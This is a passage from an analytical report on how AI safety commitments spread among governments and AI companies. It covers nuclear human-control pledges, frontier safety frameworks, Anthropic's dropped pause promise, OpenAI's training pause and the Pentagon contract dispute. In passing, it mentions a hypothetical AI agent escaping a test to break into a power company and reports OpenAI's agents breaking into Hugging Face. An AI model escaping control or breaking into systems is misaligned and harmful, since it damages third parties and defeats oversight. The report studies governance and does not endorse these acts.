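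The incident channel is a clearer example of a confidence-building measure than either statement about human control. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for an attack, and a prompt call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call and claim it was an accident. The channel would therefore work much better if the two sides had already agreed on what evidence to share, but Berkowitz reports that it is not even clear which incidents would justify using it.

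The Shenzhen understanding fits the category less well. Its rule that no major operation may begin without a human would limit what armies do, so its content is closer to arms control. But the two governments have published no text that defines a major operation or what a human must do to count as involved, so neither could tell whether the other was breaking the rule.

Kimball thinks the principle of keeping a human in the loop is necessary but far too weak, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account. Leaders under pressure may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, or choose from a list of options that software has drawn up. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could also discuss automated "firebreaks" to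 stop AI in command systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, and move away from plans for rapid retaliation to give humans more time to decide.

These proposals would restore much of what the word "informing" covered in the 2022 promise. China would find them harder to accept than the Lima sentence, and so would the United States, whose forces are also adding AI to the systems that inform nuclear decisions. If China accepted them after the United States had changed its own systems, that would be stronger evidence that China was following the United States than anything either government said in Lima or Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

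## Do AI companies take over their competitors' safety commitments?

AI companies have copied and dropped one another's safety commitments more openly than governments have. Their documents are a good second test of whether adopting a commitment first influences competitors, because companies publish and date them and often list what changed between versions.

The main document is a frontier safety framework, which covers a company's most capable ("frontier") models. The company chooses a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would create a severe risk. It then tests its models for the ability, usually during training and again before release. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, for the worst dangers, trains it further. Some safeguards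 stop customers from misusing the model, for example by blocking questions about pathogens. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the blocks.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed three months later with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind dates its first Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024.

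Four days after that, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

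Four more companies signed later. METR's updated comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts twelve published frameworks, so nine of those companies published only after promising governments that they would. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

As in the Geneva talks, Chinese organisations accepted much of the idea of safety commitments but wrote their own documents. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models, set up safety teams and be more transparent, but not to stop development at a particular threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to the Western model in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published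 a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The Seoul commitments already included thresholds for intolerable risk, so they are at least as likely a source for the framework as any American company's policy.

### The same threshold in different words

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required stronger safeguards for a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A month earlier, OpenAI had set its "High" biological and chemical threshold at meaningful help for novices, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The two definitions would probably apply to many of the same models, although their full texts share no two consecutive words.

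OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools. If competitors' models count as available tools, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a more dangerous model, while OpenAI's stays the same.

| Framework | Biological threshold | When the company would stop or pause development |
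|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | If a model in training needs stronger security than the company has |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices, compared with 2021 tools | At a higher "Critical" threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | No explicit promise; describes when further development is acceptable |
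| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill can do complex laboratory work | If it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help for someone with, say, a science education | If it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Amazon | A non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No promise; withholds release only |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | No promise |

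Fewer competitors seem to have adopted the stricter safety promises. METR found promises about release safeguards, accountability and future updates in all twelve frameworks. Nine included capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting release, but only eight set conditions for halting development. That count of eight may be too high, because it includes Google DeepMind, which lists examples of acceptable risk but doesn't promise to stop when a model falls outside them.

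A few unusual phrases suggest direct copying. Microsoft's highest biological threshold covers a model that helps an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and OpenAI's contains the same seven words. Microsoft also grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, a scale OpenAI used until April 2025, when it removed the two lower grades. This is good evidence that Microsoft worked from the first version of OpenAI's commitments. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI as well as a competitor, so the borrowing is more like that between allies than between rivals.

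Another match is harder to interpret. Anthropic and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, both describe a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" scaling as a threshold for AI that does AI research. Either company could have copied the other, or both could have taken the phrase from an adviser.

### Credit in the footnotes

Two footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provide the kind of evidence that is missing for governments. In one, OpenAI writes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In the other, it acknowledges that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework".

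Meta published its framework in February 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's first version, so influence went from a late adopter back to an early one. Two of OpenAI's five criteria, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", have the same names as Meta's and almost the same definitions.

Copying a competitor's criteria did not necessarily make OpenAI's framework stricter. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion, and planned to handle it through usage rules and other policies instead. Although OpenAI and Google DeepMind read each other's documents, they disagreed about which dangers to include. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

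### Was it a race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that a safety measure is practical, because competitors will then match it to keep their reputations, staff and customers. The order in which companies adopted safety commitments in 2023 and 2024 fits this argument, and OpenAI's footnote shows that the company studied Anthropic's policy closely.

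However, METR is an obvious common source of these policies. It proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and its *Published company policies* offers companies example frameworks and advice. Two companies whose staff used to work together and that consulted the same adviser could easily write similar policies without either trying to outdo the other.

Governments also applied pressure from the start. In October 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI released its framework seven weeks later, soon after the summit. Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies published theirs after it. So of the eleven companies that published after Anthropic, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before signing a promise to publish.

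Anthropic may still have influenced its rivals. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, tests and conditions for stopping, all of which Anthropic's policy already contained. Officials may have taken Anthropic's practice and asked every company to adopt it. If so, Anthropic's example reached companies that had no wish to imitate it, partly through government pressure.

Since then, some of the commitments have become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet both sets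 of rules. A competitor that publishes a framework now may be doing so to obey the law, so its framework is much weaker evidence of voluntary imitation than OpenAI's was in 2023.

Anthropic's example probably had most effect on the form of the early frameworks, and governments had most effect on how many companies wrote one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless competitor raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own caution can achieve.

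Under this clause, a competitor's weaker safeguards can lead a company to weaken its own. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a competitor's stopped 40 per cent, OpenAI could reduce its figure to 41 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor, provided that it met the other conditions. If several careful companies had the same clause, the least careful developer would determine how far they could all relax their safeguards.

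Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Safety experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised the company for publishing the new version at all.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Its first policy had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally."

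Anthropic's recommendations for developers in general differ most clearly from its own promises when a model could help expert teams create new biological weapons. It recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could steal or misuse such a model. Its own promises are to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with officials.

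Anthropic said it dropped its promise because of a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped its promise before it ever had to pause alone, whereas Gorbachev ended his test moratorium after the United States had kept testing for 18 months.

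People disagree about how firm Anthropic's promise to pause was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. In that case, OpenAI's 2025 clause may also have followed Anthropic's example, since companies can copy escape clauses as well as commitments. A critic replying to the post on another forum recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A competitor that had heard the same thing would have had reason to treat the pause as a real commitment.

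Version 3.0 still includes some promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
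| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises omit the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The second promise is fragile because it depends on all such competitors containing the risk. If Anthropic had five of them, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of containing the risk, the chance that all five would is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

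Conditional promises can still help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the dilemma that Brekelmans described at the REAIM summit to AI companies. With the same invented payoffs, a company whose competitor will reliably copy its choice gets 3 by slowing down and 1 by refusing, so it should slow down. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

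### A pause that Anthropic did not match

OpenAI kept its stop clause and partly acted on it six months after Anthropic dropped its own. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

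Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety, and connects it to the promise in the Preparedness Framework. The pause was partial, since some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

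This is the clearest case of a company's framework being followed by restraint, but Anthropic did not join in. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The argument could be correct, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company that declines to pause has no need to or is just unwilling.

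The two companies both used the term "pacing". OpenAI used it for its policy, and Axios reports that all the frontier companies had settled on the term and signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter is an obvious common source for the term. One signatory paused some of its training and another saw no need to, so the shared term was a poor guide to what either would do.

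### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Two days after loosening its safety framework, Anthropic refused to loosen a separate commitment, which bars the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's CEO explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

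He objected to the weapons for a practical and possibly temporary reason. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

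On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", as Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) recounts. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
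|---|---|---|
| General permission | Refused "any lawful use" | Accepts "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons at present | Model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even if currently legal | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
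| Other limits | None | No high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities |
| Enforcement | Exclusions in the contract | Contract terms, OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only access and cleared staff |

OpenAI said it had the same two "red lines" as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the weapons clause in its contract is weaker than that suggests, because it depends on what the law and the Pentagon require, whereas Anthropic would decide for itself that a fully autonomous weapon was off limits. The Pentagon's directive bans no class of weapon, so it is unclear which weapons OpenAI's clause excludes.

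OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud added protection beyond the contract, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link. A drone with a working link might still take instructions from a data centre, although OpenAI's filters and staff could then intervene. The company also said that later changes to law or policy would not weaken its terms, because the contract refers to the current rules. However, the published wording attaches the 2023 date to the directive's testing requirement, and the sentence about human control has no date.

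Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI's commitments on surveillance. OpenAI's first published terms did not mention purchased data. Four days after Amodei complained about the use of such data, OpenAI added a ban on surveillance using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and did not credit Anthropic, but elsewhere on the same page it answered Anthropic's arguments point by point. The timing and content make influence likely but don't prove it, because other critics could have raised the same objection.

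Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal, unlike most AI commitments. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to believe that Anthropic meant what it said, but still accepted the broader permission. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk, and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms.

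The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). While the September ruling stands, any other company considering the same refusal has to expect a similar penalty.

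### How far companies resemble states

AI companies can usually copy each other's safety commitments more easily than rival states can. Their staff move between companies, they consult the same advisers, and they can credit a competitor in a footnote without seeming disloyal. Most importantly, governments can turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, while no authority can do that to the United States, China or Russia. Much of the spread of safety frameworks came after governments asked for them.

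We can probably learn more about states from the retreat from unilateral promises. Anthropic feared that pausing alone would only benefit less careful competitors, and a defence ministry has the same worry about a rival army. If this fear led a company to change its policy even though its competitors mostly publish their safety rules, it should be at least as strong between armies that hide theirs. However, armies absorb AI slowly, so a state might lose less than a company would by waiting a few months.

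The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are the closest match to rival states, because they compete with American companies across the same political divide. All three are among the eight signatories that METR does not count as having published a frontier safety framework. If those eight were chosen at random from the twenty signatories, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of their including all three Chinese companies. That hints at a real difference, but three companies is a very small sample. Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States had not published a framework either, so either politics or a shortage of money or staff could explain the gap.

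A company's commitment also does not bind its government. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of certain uses, but the Pentagon could still turn to another supplier for them. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's policy would therefore learn very little about what the American military was willing to do.
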